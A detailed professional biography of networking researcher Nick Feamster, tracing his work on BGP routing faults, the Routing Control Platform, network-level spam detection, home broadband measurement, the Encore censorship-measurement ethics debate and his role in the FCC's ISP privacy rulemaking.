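# Nick Feamster: a professional biography of the networking researcher, from MIT to the University of Chicago

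## MIT and the first research on routing and censorship, to 2005

Nick Feamster is Neubauer Professor of Computer Science at the University of Chicago. He studies how the Internet performs, what it carries, where it fails and who can interfere with it. Most of his work relies on network measurement, which means collecting data from working networks. He began with the software that directs traffic between networks, and his later subjects include spam, home broadband, censorship and public policy.

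| Dates | Institution | Degree or post |
|---|---|---|
| 2000, 2001 | Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | S.B. and M.Eng. in electrical engineering and computer science |
| 2005 | MIT | Ph.D. in computer science |
| 2005 | Princeton University | Postdoctoral research with Jennifer Rexford |
| 2006–2014 | Georgia Tech and the University of Maryland | Faculty posts |
| 2015–2019 | Princeton University | Professor; director of the Center for Information Technology Policy |
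| Since 2019 | University of Chicago | Neubauer Professor; director posts at the Center for Data and Computing and the Data Science Institute |

Feamster's official University of Chicago biography lists his degrees and most of his posts. *Feamster Joins Princeton Computer Science Department* (Princeton University, 2015) adds that he arrived at Princeton in January 2015 after nine years at Georgia Tech.

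A networking researcher studies the systems that move data between computers. Part of the job is designing a new protocol (the rules machines follow when they exchange messages), building a prototype and testing it. The other part is closer to field science, because nobody has a complete plan of the Internet and the people who run parts of it often do not know how those parts behave together.

Data crosses the Internet in packets, small blocks that each carry a destination address. Machines called routers read the address and pass the packet from one to the next. No single owner controls the route. The Internet had over 17,000 independently run networks, according to *Detecting BGP Configuration Faults with Static Analysis* (Feamster and Balakrishnan, 2005). A packet from a home in Boston to a web server in Tokyo may cross an Internet service provider (ISP), a long-distance carrier or two,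 and the server's hosting network. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which addresses they can reach. Each network adds its own number to an announcement before passing it on, so a router can identify the networks along a route. A router that receives several routes to the same place picks one, first by its owner's preferences and then by criteria such as path length.

### Student work on web security and censorship

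Feamster earned all three of his degrees at MIT. He was also an early employee of LookSmart, a web search company, and according to the University of Chicago, he wrote its first web crawler, a program that follows links between web pages and collects their contents.

His first prize-winning paper, *Dos and Don'ts of Client Authentication on the Web* (Fu, Sit and colleagues, 2001), dealt with logins. A website usually recognizes a returning user by a cookie, a piece of text that the site stores in the browser and the browser sends back with every request. If the cookie serves as proof of login, it must be hard to forge. Feamster and his three co-authors examined 27 sites. They weakened the login protection on two, gained unauthorized access on eight, and extracted the secret key that one site used to make its cookies.

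That last site was *The Wall Street Journal*'s WSJ.com. It joined the username to a secret string, "March20", and scrambled the result with a standard Unix function that reads only the first eight characters. With a seven-letter username, only one character of the secret is scrambled, so an attacker can find it in at most 128 guesses. A six-letter username then exposes the next character, and so on. At one query a second, the whole attack took 17 minutes, when it would have taken about two billion years if the protection had worked as intended.

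Most of the sites later fixed the problems. The survey was informal, so its proportions can't be taken as rates for the whole web in 2001. The attacks required only the ability to open accounts and send queries, which almost any user had, and no access to anyone's network traffic. The paper won the best student paper award at that year's security symposium of USENIX, an association that runs computer systems conferences.

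Feamster's work on a system called Infranet won a second student prize at the 2002 symposium. Anti-censorship tools of the time mostly sent a user's requests through a relay, often over an encrypted connection. A censor could block well-known relays, or even all encrypted connections, because so much of the web was available without them. *Infranet* (Feamster, Balazinska and colleagues, 2002) proposed hiding the requests inside ordinary browsing instead.

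The user runs a small program, and a cooperating website runs matching software while still serving its normal pages. The two programs first agree on a secret key. To request a blocked page, the user's program visits pages on the cooperating site in an order that encodes the request. The server divides the list of possible addresses into ranges, one for each link on the current page. The program follows the link whose range contains the address the user wants, and the server divides that range again, repeating the process until it has the full address. The server then fetches the blocked page and hides it in the fine detail of images on its own site, so a censor monitoring the connection sees only someone browsing a website with images.

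The system was slow but usable. A choice among eight links carries three bits of information. In a log of 174,100 web addresses, weighted by popularity, singling out one address took 16.5 bits on average. The team's formula divides 16.5 by three, rounds up and adds two, which gives eight visible page requests for each hidden one. On two MIT sites, half of the hidden requests needed six visible ones or fewer, and 90% needed ten or fewer. Each visible response carried back about one kilobyte of hidden data, while a typical front page of the period was ten kilobytes before compression.

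The harder problem was finding sites willing to cooperate. To protect its secret users, a site had to hide data in the images it sent to everybody, and in the worst case its throughput fell to 32% of an ordinary server's. The designers hoped that site operators would accept this out of altruism or a belief in free speech. A censor could also set up its own cooperating site and note who sent it meaningful requests. *Thwarting Web Censorship with Untrusted Messenger Discovery*, a follow-up by Feamster, Balazinska and colleagues, addressed the problem, shared by every such system, of how users can discover the helpers without the censor discovering and blocking them too.

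The 2002 paper states that it "largely ignores the many related political, legal, and policy issues". That was a reasonable limit for a student project, but it was harder to keep to in later work such as Encore, a system for measuring censorship from Feamster's time at Georgia Tech.

### Finding router faults before they cause outages

Feamster wrote his doctoral thesis on routing, advised by Hari Balakrishnan of MIT. He credits Jennifer Rexford, then a researcher at AT&T Labs, with introducing him to the subject. They had worked together since 2001. Biographies date the doctorate to 2005, and he submitted the thesis on September 30 of that year, but the degree is dated February 2006.

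BGP leaves each network free to set its own preferences, and operators write those preferences into configuration files, router by router. A network of 500 routers typically had more than a million lines of configuration. Operators usually found a mistake by loading the files onto live equipment and seeing what went wrong. Feamster (2006), in *Proactive Techniques for Correct and Predictable Internet Routing*, looked for ways to know beforehand, which first required a definition of correct behavior. He settled on three properties:

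- Path visibility: if a usable path exists, the routers learn about it.
- Route validity: if a router has learned a route, packets can actually follow it to the destination.
- Safety: the exchange of routes settles down instead of swinging between alternatives forever.

An operator can check much of the first two properties with access to a single network's files. Safety is harder to check, because two networks' policies can each be sensible and still conflict. The thesis derives conditions under which such conflicts can never make the protocol oscillate.

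The practical result was rcc, the router configuration checker, which uses static analysis, meaning that it examines configuration files without running them. It translates different manufacturers' configuration languages into one set of database tables, then queries the tables for violations. One query finds connections that one router's file sets up and the other router's file omits. Operators rarely write down what they intend, so rcc has to infer it from common practice and from patterns. For example, if a network treats a neighbor identically at every connection point except one, the exception is probably a mistake.

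Feamster and Balakrishnan ran the checker on 17 working networks, ranging from two routers to more than 500. It found over 1,000 faults that the operators had not detected, and every network had some. In one network, four routers referred to filters that nobody had defined, so a large ISP would have accepted any route a neighbor announced and passed it to the rest of the Internet. A failure of that kind had happened in 1997. In a network of only three routers, the operator had accidentally removed a needed connection.

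The total includes 420 half-configured connections, many of them probably harmless leftovers, and 231 cases of inconsistent announcements to a neighbor, of which only about twenty were certainly accidental. The checker could miss real faults and flag harmless ones, and it analyzed one network's BGP files at a time. Feamster and Balakrishnan put less weight on the count than on how many kinds of fault turned up at least once. The operators had also volunteered, so they may not have been typical, though careless operators seem unlikely to have been the keenest to take part. More than 65 operators had downloaded the tool by the time of publication. The paper won a best paper award at the 2005 USENIX Symposium on Networked Systems Design and Implementation (NSDI).

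### The Routing Control Platform

Many of the faults came from the way routes spread inside a single network, and Feamster and Balakrishnan wanted to replace that mechanism. Their proposed replacement was the Routing Control Platform, which they had described in 2004 with Rexford and two others at AT&T in *The Case for Separating Routing from Routers*. Caesar, Caldwell, Feamster, Rexford and two others built and tested the platform in *Design and Implementation of a Routing Control Platform* (2005), and thanked three AT&T employees for suggesting the underlying idea.

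In a carrier network with 100 routers, the ones at the edge receive routes from neighboring networks, and the others need that information to choose an exit. The simplest arrangement is a standing connection, or session, between every pair of routers. That requires 4,950 sessions (100 × 99 ÷ 2, since each session joins two routers), and adding one more router requires another 100.

Large carriers avoid this with route reflectors. A reflector is a router that gathers the available routes, picks one for each destination and passes it to a group of client routers. When several exits are otherwise equal, a router normally uses the nearest one, but the exit nearest to the reflector may not be the nearest to its clients.

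Suppose routers A and B sit side by side in the middle of the country, with A slightly to the west. A's reflector is in the east and selects the eastern exit, which A can reach only through B. B's reflector is in the west and selects the western exit, which B can reach only through A. A packet that arrives at A goes back and forth between the two routers until the network discards it. Both routers are working correctly, but each is using an exit that suited its reflector's location rather than its own.

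The Routing Control Platform makes the choice centrally, with the whole network in view:

1. One module collects the internal map, with the cost of the path between every pair of routers.
2. A second module holds a session with each router and collects the routes that the edge routers have learned from outside.
3. A third module works out, for each router separately, the route that router would have chosen if it had known everything.
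4. The second module sends each router its own answer.

In the example, the platform gives A the western exit and B the eastern one, which removes the loop. The carrier needs 100 sessions instead of 4,950, and its routers need no new software because the platform communicates with them through ordinary BGP.

The design allows several copies of the central system in case one fails. Each copy assigns routes only in the parts of the network where it has the full map and all the routes. Two copies with the same information compute the same routes, so once the network has settled they need no extra mechanism to stay consistent.

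Caesar and colleagues tested a prototype by replaying a day of routing messages from a large ISP's backbone. For changes announced by other networks, 90% of decisions took no more than 726 microseconds of computation. Changes inside the network took much longer to process, because a single failed link can alter the nearest exit for many routers and destinations. When both kinds of message arrived in real time, the 90th percentile rose to 192 seconds. Conventional routers were also slow to handle internal changes, with delays of one to two minutes "not uncommon". The team cut the figure to 0.158 seconds by ignoring internal changes unless they made an exit unreachable, but admitted that this was somewhat optimistic. To get that speed, carriers would have to stop always using the nearest exit.

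Rexford had moved to Princeton by the time the paper appeared, and Feamster did postdoctoral research with her there in 2005. They became colleagues again in 2015, when he joined the Princeton faculty.

### A share in software-defined networking

In May 2015 the paper won NSDI's Test of Time award, which recognizes papers about ten years old that have had lasting influence. Princeton University's *Feamster and Rexford win NSDI Test of Time Award* (2015) credits it with having "laid foundations for what we now call" software-defined networking (SDN). In SDN, central software controls where traffic goes, while routers and switches only forward it.

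In *The Road to SDN*, Feamster, Rexford and Ellen Zegura, a Georgia Tech computer scientist, give a more cautious account than the university did in announcing Feamster and Rexford's prize. They divide the history into three stages and expressly decline to say which project directly influenced which. From the mid-1990s, researchers on "active networks" tried to make the equipment inside a network programmable. From about 2001 to 2007, several groups separated the software that chooses paths from the hardware that forwards packets. The Routing Control Platform, SoftRouter and other projects belong to this stage. The third stage began in 2007 with OpenFlow, a Stanford project that gave outside software a common way to control switches. The term SDN was coined in an article about OpenFlow to describe that project.

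They also acknowledge the earlier systems' limits. Relying on BGP let the platform run on existing routers immediately, but meant it could only choose paths by destination address. OpenFlow, which equipment makers adopted widely, had rules that could match traffic on 13 fields and drop or modify packets as well as forward them.

The two are nevertheless connected. *How the U.S. National Science Foundation Enabled Software-Defined Networking*, written by researchers whose own groups received the foundation's money, says that 4D, a later design for centralized control, built on and generalized the platform work at AT&T. Feamster and colleagues write that Ethane, a system for controlling access to company networks, applied the 4D approach, and that its simple switch became the basis of the original OpenFlow design. So Princeton's claim is fair if "foundations" means some of the foundations.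 For the link to 4D, the foundation's history cites the 2004 proposal, with Feamster as first author, rather than the 2005 paper that won the prize.

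## Georgia Tech and Maryland: spam, home broadband and censorship, 2006 to 2014

Feamster joined Georgia Tech in 2006 as an assistant professor and ran its Network Operations and Internet Security (NOISE) Lab. In the summer of 2012 he moved to the University of Maryland. The university's *Nick Feamster and Elaine Shi join CS @ Maryland* introduces him as the first Darnell-Kanal Associate Professor of Computer Science, with another appointment in its cybersecurity center.

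He stayed at Maryland for about a year at most. He was an associate professor at Georgia Tech again by August 1, 2013, the date of Georgia Tech's *How Nick Feamster Developed the First College SDN Course* (2013). He became a full professor there in March 2014, according to Georgia Tech's *New Professors in SCS* (2014), and left for Princeton the following January. His short official biographies omit Maryland, and Princeton's figure of nine years at Georgia Tech is correct only if it includes the Maryland year.

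### Catching spam by how it travels

In 2006 the usual way to stop spam was to filter messages by their contents. A filter such as SpamAssassin checked each message's text and headers for telltale features. This caught a lot of spam, but spammers could easily reword their messages, even varying the wording for each recipient. The people maintaining the filter therefore had to keep rewriting its rules and collecting fresh spam to train it on.

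In *Understanding the Network-Level Behavior of Spammers* (2006), Feamster and his doctoral student Anirudh Ramachandran studied how spam is delivered. A machine that delivers email has to open a connection to the recipient's mail server, and the server has to be able to reply. So although a spammer can forge most of a message's header, the delivering machine's numeric (IP) address is hard to fake. That address shows which network the machine is on. The server can also check how long a route to the address has existed, and can often infer the machine's operating system from small quirks in its packets. To change these traits, a spammer needs a new provider, new addresses or a new set of hijacked computers.

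To collect spam, the two researchers registered a domain with no real users, so that everything sent to it was junk. From August 2004 to early January 2006, it received 10,103,837 messages from about 1.2 million IP addresses. For each message, the server logged the sender's IP address, the network path back to it, the sender's probable operating system and whether the address appeared on any of eight blacklists (shared lists of known spam sources). A monitor on the same network recorded BGP updates. For comparison, the researchers had a day's log of about 700,000 legitimate messages from a large email provider.

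Two networks, one in Korea and one in China, sent more than 10% of the spam, and 20 networks sent about 36%. Individual addresses changed often, and about 85% of them sent fewer than ten messages. A filter that lists single addresses is therefore always behind, while one that scores whole networks can use a more stable signal. Broad address ranges were less useful for filtering than networks, because most legitimate mail came from the same ranges as the spam.

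Many of the short-lived senders were probably bots, infected computers run by a central controller. The study had a list of 117,268 machines infected with a worm called Bobax. These machines found their controller by looking up a domain name, so researchers, with the help of the name server's operators, had pointed the name at their own computer and recorded which machines contacted it. Of the machines on the list, 4,693 had also sent spam to the trap domain. More than 65% of those did so only once, and 99% sent it fewer than 100 messages in the whole period. A volume limit at a single mail server would not catch such senders. To the researchers' surprise, the Bobax machines were more likely than the average spam source to be on a blacklist, presumably because they had already hit other domains, which is an argument for mail providers to share their data.

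Georgia Tech's *Research to Stem Spammers Accepted by Top Conference* (2006) went further and reported that the vast majority of spam came from botnets. The published evidence doesn't establish that. Of the senders whose operating system the server could identify, 95% ran Windows, but so did about 95% of all computers on the Internet. Ramachandran and Feamster called their evidence circumstantial and didn't say what share of all spam came from botnets.

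Their oddest finding took Feamster back to routing. BGP generally lets a network announce addresses that it has no right to, and a small group of spammers was exploiting this:

1. They announced a route to a huge block of addresses, often one-256th of the entire address space, or about 16.8 million addresses.
2. They sent spam from addresses scattered across the block, mostly using each address once.
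3. They withdrew the route.

On September 30, 2005, one such block of addresses, apparently from a Japanese provider, appeared, sent spam and vanished within about 15 minutes. Anyone who later tried to trace the sender would probably find no route to the address. Only half of the machines using short-lived routes were on any blacklist, compared with nearly 80% for spam in general. The technique accounted for about 1% of spam over the four months the researchers examined closely, although it reached 10% in bursts. They suggested that filters should treat a newly announced route as a warning sign.

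All of this data came from one domain, and Ramachandran and Feamster warned against applying their percentages to the whole Internet. The paper won the best student paper award at SIGCOMM, the leading conference on computer networking.

Feamster's group then built a filter on the same principle, called SNARE (Spatio-temporal Network-level Automated Reputation Engine), which judged senders by their sending behavior rather than the content of their messages. Rexford, a longtime collaborator quoted by Princeton University in 2015, credited the approach with detecting spam "much more accurately" and reported that commercial filters had adopted his techniques. Her assessment may be favorable because they worked together, but commercial adoption is fairly strong evidence that the techniques worked. At Chicago he later applied similar methods to disinformation websites.

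According to the University of Chicago, Feamster was also an early employee of Damballa, a security company, where he helped design its first botnet-detection algorithm.

Most of his honors from these years trace back to this line of work:

| Year | Honor | Work it rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | CAREER award, National Science Foundation | Kaleidoscope, a five-year project on network security and troubleshooting |
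| 2008 | Presidential Early Career Award for Scientists and Engineers (PECASE) | Cybersecurity, notably spam filtering |
| 2008 | Sloan Research Fellowship | Early-career research in general |
| 2010 | *Technology Review*'s list of top innovators under 35 | Detection of spam and other attacks, including SNARE |
| 2010 | SIGCOMM Rising Star award | Early-career research in general |

In Georgia Tech's *Nick Feamster Recognized by MIT Technology Review’s Prestigious TR35 Listing* (2010), Feamster gave his graduate students much of the credit for the *Technology Review* award.

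### Measuring broadband from inside the home

The full title of the CAREER project was "Kaleidoscope: Improving Network Operations with a View From the Edge". Georgia Tech's *Nick Feamster Receives NSF CAREER Award* (2007) describes one aim as finding out how far users and network operators could solve problems by cooperating. By 2010 Feamster was thinking about the routers at that edge, in users' homes. He told Georgia Tech Alumni Magazine (*Nick Feamster*) that homes had become one of the biggest sources of attacks because they were well connected and their owners weren't trained to run a network. But every home also had a router, which could run software.

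BISmark, the Broadband Internet Service Benchmark, applied that idea using an ordinary Netgear router loaded with measurement programs and OpenWrt, a free operating system for routers. At intervals the router exchanged test traffic with a nearby server and recorded throughput (how much data gets through per second), latency (how long a packet takes to make the trip) and jitter (how much that delay varies). It tested the home network as well as the ISP's line.

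Measurements from the router are useful because they exclude the home Wi-Fi, whereas a speed test on a laptop measures the Wi-Fi and the ISP's line together. If a household pays for 50 megabits per second and both the laptop and the router get 20, the fault is probably on the ISP's side. If the laptop gets 20 but the router gets 50, the Wi-Fi is causing the slowdown. A router is also on all day, so it can detect a line that slows down every evening.

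Feamster and colleagues won an award at the Internet Measurement Conference for a study of what slows down web pages on home connections. They found that above roughly 16 megabits per second, latency was the main bottleneck, because loading a page involves many short exchanges that each wait for a reply, and a faster line does little to shorten the wait. Customers therefore can't judge a connection by its advertised speed alone.

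In a slide presentation, Feamster said the project's goal was "better transparency for network performance". He also noted that ISPs had their own interests, since some were becoming content providers. BISmark offered evidence from the customer's side of the line. Without such evidence, a regulator checking whether customers get what they pay for would depend heavily on the companies it regulates. Feamster later worked regularly with the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecommunications regulator, and at Princeton he used BISmark data in a dispute over ISPs and privacy.

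The routers could also look for infections. *Panoptes*, a Georgia Tech poster by Grover and Feamster, described checking the domain names that each device in a home looked up against a blacklist of malicious sites. An ISP can tell that a home has an infected device but not which one, because from outside all the devices share one address. A monitor that can identify the infected device can also see which sites each member of the household visits. The poster proposed handing home security to a "trusted" third party, which only partly solves this problem.

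### PEERING: experiments on the live Internet

BISmark observed networks without changing them. Routing researchers wanted to change networks and observe the effects, but generally only an ISP could do that. Most relied on simulation or theory, neither of which carried over well to practice.

Around 2010 Feamster and his doctoral student Valas Valancius built Transit Portal, a system that let researchers announce routes on the real Internet. GENI, a National Science Foundation program for large-scale networking experiments, funded the work. Transit Portal connected to other networks at Internet exchange points, where networks hand traffic to each other directly, so a single connection could reach hundreds of them. Servers between the researchers and the rest of the Internet filtered every announcement to stop a bad experiment from disrupting anyone's traffic. Feamster told the University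 of Chicago that the exchange operators still needed persuading, including those of AMS-IX, the large Amsterdam exchange.

The system grew into PEERING, which Feamster and colleagues described in 2014 in "PEERING: An AS for Us". (An AS, or autonomous system, is an independently run network.) It let users announce a route, watch the traffic respond and withdraw the route, roughly as the spammers of 2005 had done, but openly and under supervision. Researchers have used it to test ways of repairing routing failures, to prototype exchange points run by SDN and to diagnose why paths change.

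The paper recently won the Test of Time award of the Internet Measurement Conference. Ethan Katz-Bassett took over the project after GENI ended, first at the University of Southern California and then at Columbia. His team has kept it running for more than a decade and extended it to more exchanges, and Feamster attributes its lasting influence largely to them.

### Encore and the question of consent

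PEERING had guardrails to protect other people's networks. Feamster and Sam Burnett built Encore at Georgia Tech, and that project raised the question of how to protect the people themselves.

To find out what a country blocks, researchers need computers inside it, but volunteers are scarce and some run a risk by taking part. *Encore* (Burnett and Feamster, 2015) instead uses the browsers of visitors to a cooperating website. The site's owner adds one line of code, which invisibly makes each visitor's browser try to load something, usually a small image, from a site that may be blocked. Browsers stop one site from reading most of another site's data, but they let a page display another site's images and detect when one fails to load. The code sends the result to the researchers, who infer the visitor's country from the IP address.

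Images fail to load for many reasons, so a single failure is weak evidence of blocking. Burnett and Feamster assumed that an unblocked site would load at least 70% of the time, and suspected blocking only when a site loaded too rarely for that rate to be plausible. For example, they would suspect blocking if 20 attempts produced ten or fewer successes, because a result that low has less than a 5% chance of occurring at a 70% success rate. The site also had to load often enough in other countries to pass the same test there.

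Between May 2014 and January 2015, Encore collected 141,626 measurements from 88,260 IP addresses in 170 countries, through at least 17 cooperating websites. It detected the blocking of YouTube in Pakistan, Iran and China, and of Twitter and Facebook in China and Iran. These blocks were already known, so they were a good test of the method but revealed little new. Encore could show only that a site was unreachable, not how the censor had blocked it.

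Most visitors did not know that their browsers were doing this. When collection began in March 2014, the target list had more than 300 addresses. They came from Herdict, a project that collects reports of blocked sites, and its list included human rights and press freedom groups. Ben Zevenbergen, then a graduate student, contacted the team with concerns about people in repressive countries, according to the "Encore" section of *Bit by Bit*. On April 2 the team cut the list to favicons, the small icons that identify websites, to get more data per target. On May 5 it cut the list again, this time for ethical reasons, and the measurements in the published paper cover only Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. Ordinary web pages routinely contact those three sites through "like" buttons and embedded videos, so one more request would hardly stand out.

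That is a good defense of the final list, but it doesn't cover the about seven weeks before May 5. The team also kept using the earlier data for a time after the cut. Two days later it submitted a paper to another conference with results from the March list, and in September it submitted one based on the April list.

SIGCOMM accepted the paper in 2015 after a heated debate and printed a statement above the abstract from its program committee, the researchers who choose the papers. The committee appreciated the technical work but did not endorse the technique or the experiments. It wanted future guidelines to bar experiments that expose users to "an appreciable risk of substantial harm absent informed consent". It would have rejected the paper unread if the team had not consulted its universities' institutional review boards, which oversee research on people, and it noted that the boards had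 not flagged the work as unethical. The boards at Georgia Tech and Princeton had not approved the work either; they had declined to review it formally because it wasn't research on human subjects.

Burnett and Feamster conceded that Encore "is clearly capable of exposing its users to some level of risk", but they argued against asking for consent. Doing so would mean explaining cross-site web requests to strangers in dozens of languages, and fewer people would take part, leaving the work to activists who already put themselves in danger. They added that consent doesn't make a request safer and may make it more dangerous, because someone who agreed to take part can no longer plausibly deny knowing about it. They also argued that users have little control over what their browsers load, and that each measurement proves less as such measurements become more common.

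The fullest analysis from outside the project was Narayanan and Zevenbergen's *No Encore for Encore?* (2015). Neither was fully independent, since Zevenbergen had raised the original concerns and Arvind Narayanan was by then Feamster's colleague at Princeton. They agreed that Encore fell outside the standard definition of human-subjects research, but thought the definition was inadequate. It covers what the researcher learns about a person, whereas the danger here lay in what a censor might record. They also rejected advertising trackers as a moral standard, because trackers violate people's expectations too, and academics who use them as the benchmark risk joining an "ethical race to the bottom". They noted that deniability is of little use to a defendant in a country without fair trials.

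Narayanan and Zevenbergen found little information on whether governments punish people merely for trying to open a blocked page. They cited Roger Dingledine, who leads the anti-censorship project Tor, as seeing little reprisal against passive readers. Repeated visits to a banned religious group's site might be riskier, and nobody could check the law in 170 countries. Overall, they judged Encore fairly favorably, finding significant benefits and some potential harms that the researchers could reduce. Their main criticism was that the project wasn't open enough. Encore's own site carried a notice and a way to opt out. Its installation instructions showed other site owners how to tell visitors about Encore and let them switch it off, but according to its FAQ, those owners probably had no duty to do so.

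That last criticism seems the hardest to answer. There are reasonable arguments against full informed consent, but requiring a visible notice on every participating site would have been far less of a burden, and it would have given visitors a chance to refuse. Burnett and Feamster accepted that their field needed rules it didn't yet have. They consulted ethics specialists at Oxford, Harvard's Berkman Center and Citizen Lab, and helped bring about a SIGCOMM workshop on the ethics of networking research.

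## Princeton and the move into technology policy, 2015 to 2019

Feamster joined Princeton as a full professor in January 2015. Later that year he also became acting director of its Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), when Edward Felten left to become a deputy chief technology officer at the White House. Felten, a computer scientist known for exposing flaws in voting machines, had founded the center in 2005. It belongs to both the engineering and public policy schools, and it tries to put technical findings into a form that policymakers can use.

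According to Princeton Computer Science's *CITP* (2016), he was to stay in the post through July 2017. But Felten was back as director by April 2017, according to Princeton Computer Science's *Returning from Washington, Felten seeks dialogue between technology and policy* (2017). By 2018 Feamster was deputy director. Later biographies say only that he "directed" the center, without mentioning that he was standing in for Felten, for about two years at most. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society in computing, elected him a Fellow in 2016.

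### What household devices give away

Sarthak Grover, who had worked with Feamster on the Panoptes poster, was by now a doctoral student at Princeton. He and Roya Ensafi, a fellow at CITP, bought several popular Internet of Things (IoT) devices, connected them to a laboratory network and recorded their traffic. They had expected encryption to defeat them. It was much easier than that, as Feamster reported in *Who Will Secure the Internet of Things?*, on CITP's blog. Grover and Feamster (2016), in *The Internet of Unpatched Things*, went through the results device by device:

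| Device | What an eavesdropper could read | What the traffic revealed anyway |
|---|---|---|
| PixStar photo frame | Everything, including the owner's email address | The brand of the frame |
| Sharx security camera | The video, although viewing it normally took a password | The brand of the camera |
| Ubi smart speaker | Voice chats and readings of sound, light, temperature and humidity | The brand, and contact with Google's servers |
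| Nest thermostat | A zip code, in incoming weather updates | The brand, from its lookups and an unusual port number |
| SmartThings hub | Nothing | The presence of a hub, from a small burst of packets every ten seconds |

The last column matters because encryption does not remove the information in it. Before a device can contact its manufacturer's server, it must look up the server's numeric address through the Domain Name System (DNS). In 2016, devices nearly always sent these lookups in plain text, so anyone observing the traffic could identify a camera from its regular lookups of a camera company's domain.

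Traffic volume is also informative. Grover and Feamster switched a SmartThings outlet on and off from a phone and plotted the bytes sent in each ten-second interval. The pattern differed from that of a door sensor on the same hub, even though the hub encrypted everything. Someone who learned to recognize the door sensor's pattern could work out when the household left for work. Grover and Feamster labeled this part work in progress. It suggested that an observer might identify the type of device and activity, though perhaps not the exact product.

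Grover presented the findings in January 2016 at PrivacyCon, a conference run by the US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and concluded "Be Afraid!" Nest had already fixed its leak. After the press coverage, the company pointed out that the zip code was one the user entered during setup, not the thermostat's own location. Feamster asked when anyone would enter a zip code other than their own. Tests on a handful of devices in a laboratory can't show how common such faults were across the market, but these were popular products, and the faults took little skill to find.

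He was less sure about the remedy. Manufacturers had little interest in patching cheap devices, and owners often could not patch them. He suggested, among other things, that each device provide a manifest, a short machine-readable statement of its type, its software version and the servers it was expected to contact. A home router could then flag a thermostat that started contacting servers not on its list. He acknowledged that a manifest would create security risks of its own, presumably because an attacker could read it too.

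Later work moved from the laboratory into people's homes. In 2019, Feamster and several Princeton colleagues released IoT Inspector, a free program that runs on an ordinary computer. It routes the traffic of other devices on the network through that computer and shows the owner which servers each device contacts. Users could also share the data with the researchers, who had previously had to buy every device they wanted to study.

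### The dispute with Peter Swire

An ISP is well placed to do this kind of eavesdropping because all of a home's traffic crosses its network. This became a policy question after the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service in 2015. The change ended the FTC's authority over ISPs' privacy practices and left the FCC to write rules for them. In January 2016, more than fifty public interest groups urged the FCC to do so, arguing that ISPs had a "comprehensive view" of what their customers did online.

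Peter Swire, a professor of law and ethics at Georgia Tech, disagreed. In February he and his co-authors argued in a 125-page working paper, *Online Privacy and ISPs*, that ISPs saw only part of their customers' activity, and often less than other companies did. Broadband for America, a trade association that includes major ISPs, paid for some of the work. Swire (2016) told a Senate committee in *Testimony by Peter Swire* that he had disclosed the funding from the start and that he and his co-authors had complete editorial control.

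On March 3, 2016, Feamster sent the FCC's chairman, Tom Wheeler, a rebuttal that addressed three claims. He published much of it that week as *What Your ISP (Probably) Knows About You*, which also appeared on CITP's blog.

Swire's paper argued that any one ISP carries only a fraction of what people do online, because they use many devices on many networks. Feamster replied that the home connection alone was revealing. His BISmark routers had recorded traffic in homes, with the approval of an ethics board, and the median home had about five devices connected at any time. From traffic patterns, without looking inside packets, his group could tell what the devices were, how heavily people used them and sometimes when someone was likely to be home. They also listed the most popular domains in each of 25 households. An ISP can sometimes carry its customers' traffic away from home too. Comcast's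 Xfinity service had 10 million shared Wi-Fi hotspots by mid-2015.

Swire's best evidence was the spread of HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's protocol. Its share of traffic on the US Internet backbone rose from 13% in February 2014 to 49% in January 2016. HTTPS hides a page's contents and full address, but Feamster pointed out that it left the site's name exposed in the DNS lookup and at the start of the connection, when the browser sends the name so that the server can present the right certificate. If someone read a cancer charity's website at night, their ISP would therefore see the charity's name and the time, but not which pages they read. Most of the IoT devices Feamster's group had studied sent data without encryption.

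A virtual private network (VPN) sends a customer's traffic through an encrypted tunnel to another company's server, which should keep the ISP from reading it. Feamster noted that a computer usually gets the address of its DNS server from the ISP, and that many VPN programs didn't change that setting, so the lookups still went to the ISP. Most cameras and thermostats couldn't run VPN software. He added that traffic leaving a tunnel still passes through another ISP's network. In an experiment by Philipp Winter, a postdoctoral researcher, web requests from the exit points of the anonymity network Tor crossed more than 350 ISPs. The argument about other ISPs is weaker than the rest, because an ISP at the far end usually can't tell whose traffic it is carrying.

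Swire answered the letter the same day. He wrote that he had never claimed ISPs learn nothing, only that there were limits on how much they could see, and that his paper stated that site names, session lengths and data volumes stayed visible. He considered Feamster's facts complementary to his own. They largely were, although the letter had alleged many technical inaccuracies in the working paper, and Swire eventually withdrew two sentences of it. In an update on March 9, Feamster conceded that inaccuracies were hard to prove without better data, but he maintained that an accurate report could still leave out much of the story.

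Upturn, a technology policy group, reached a similar conclusion in its report *What ISPs Can See*. It found Swire's paper accurate in most particulars but likely to mislead, partly because the encrypted share of all traffic is a poor guide to privacy. Video accounts for so much traffic that the percentage jumps when Netflix encrypts its films, even though a small health website may remain readable. Swire responded that most non-video traffic, including email and search, was already encrypted too, and that the trend supported his argument.

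### Did Feamster take a side?

Feamster wrote in both the letter and the post that he was taking no position on regulation, and the letter does not recommend any rule. But he sent it to the official who was about to propose one, and its choice of facts was fairly one-sided. Every correction in it made ISPs look more capable of surveillance, which was the main argument for regulating them. On his blog, but not in the letter, he wrote that ISPs had good reasons to collect traffic data, such as detecting malware, and he later added that he had no idea whether they analyzed it as his group had.

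He did take a position on one part of the rule, in which he had a direct interest. Network researchers depend on data from ISPs, and a strict privacy rule might have cut off their access. In *The Effects of the Forthcoming FCC Privacy Rules on Internet Security*, another CITP post, he described filing comments with the FCC from May 2016 onward. In August he and other researchers proposed wording for an exemption. It would cover research that aimed to make networks more secure or reliable, was not intended to violate privacy, needed the ISP's data, included steps to reduce the privacy risks and had benefits that outweighed those risks.

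A reader of that post objected that nobody had asked the customers for permission, the same objection Encore had faced. The reader also argued that scrambling IP addresses piece by piece gave no protection, because each piece has only 256 possible values and anyone can compute them all. Feamster agreed that the technique was imperfect. He relied on ethics boards to judge the risks and pointed out that research on such data had led to commercial products that detect botnets.

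In the fall of 2016, the FCC adopted its rule, which required ISPs to get a customer's permission before sharing sensitive information such as browsing history, app use and location. In its order, the FCC (2016) rejected the mobility argument, citing Swire's paper as an example. It relied on Feamster by name for the point that Google or Facebook sees DNS lookups only for its own domains, while an ISP can see one whenever a customer goes to a new site. It also relied on a finding by his CITP colleagues Dillon Reisman and Arvind Narayanan that no outside tracker reached more than about a quarter of web pages. The researchers got their exemption. CITP, where Feamster was still acting director, called the rule "a positive outcome for consumer privacy", which is hard to reconcile with having no view.

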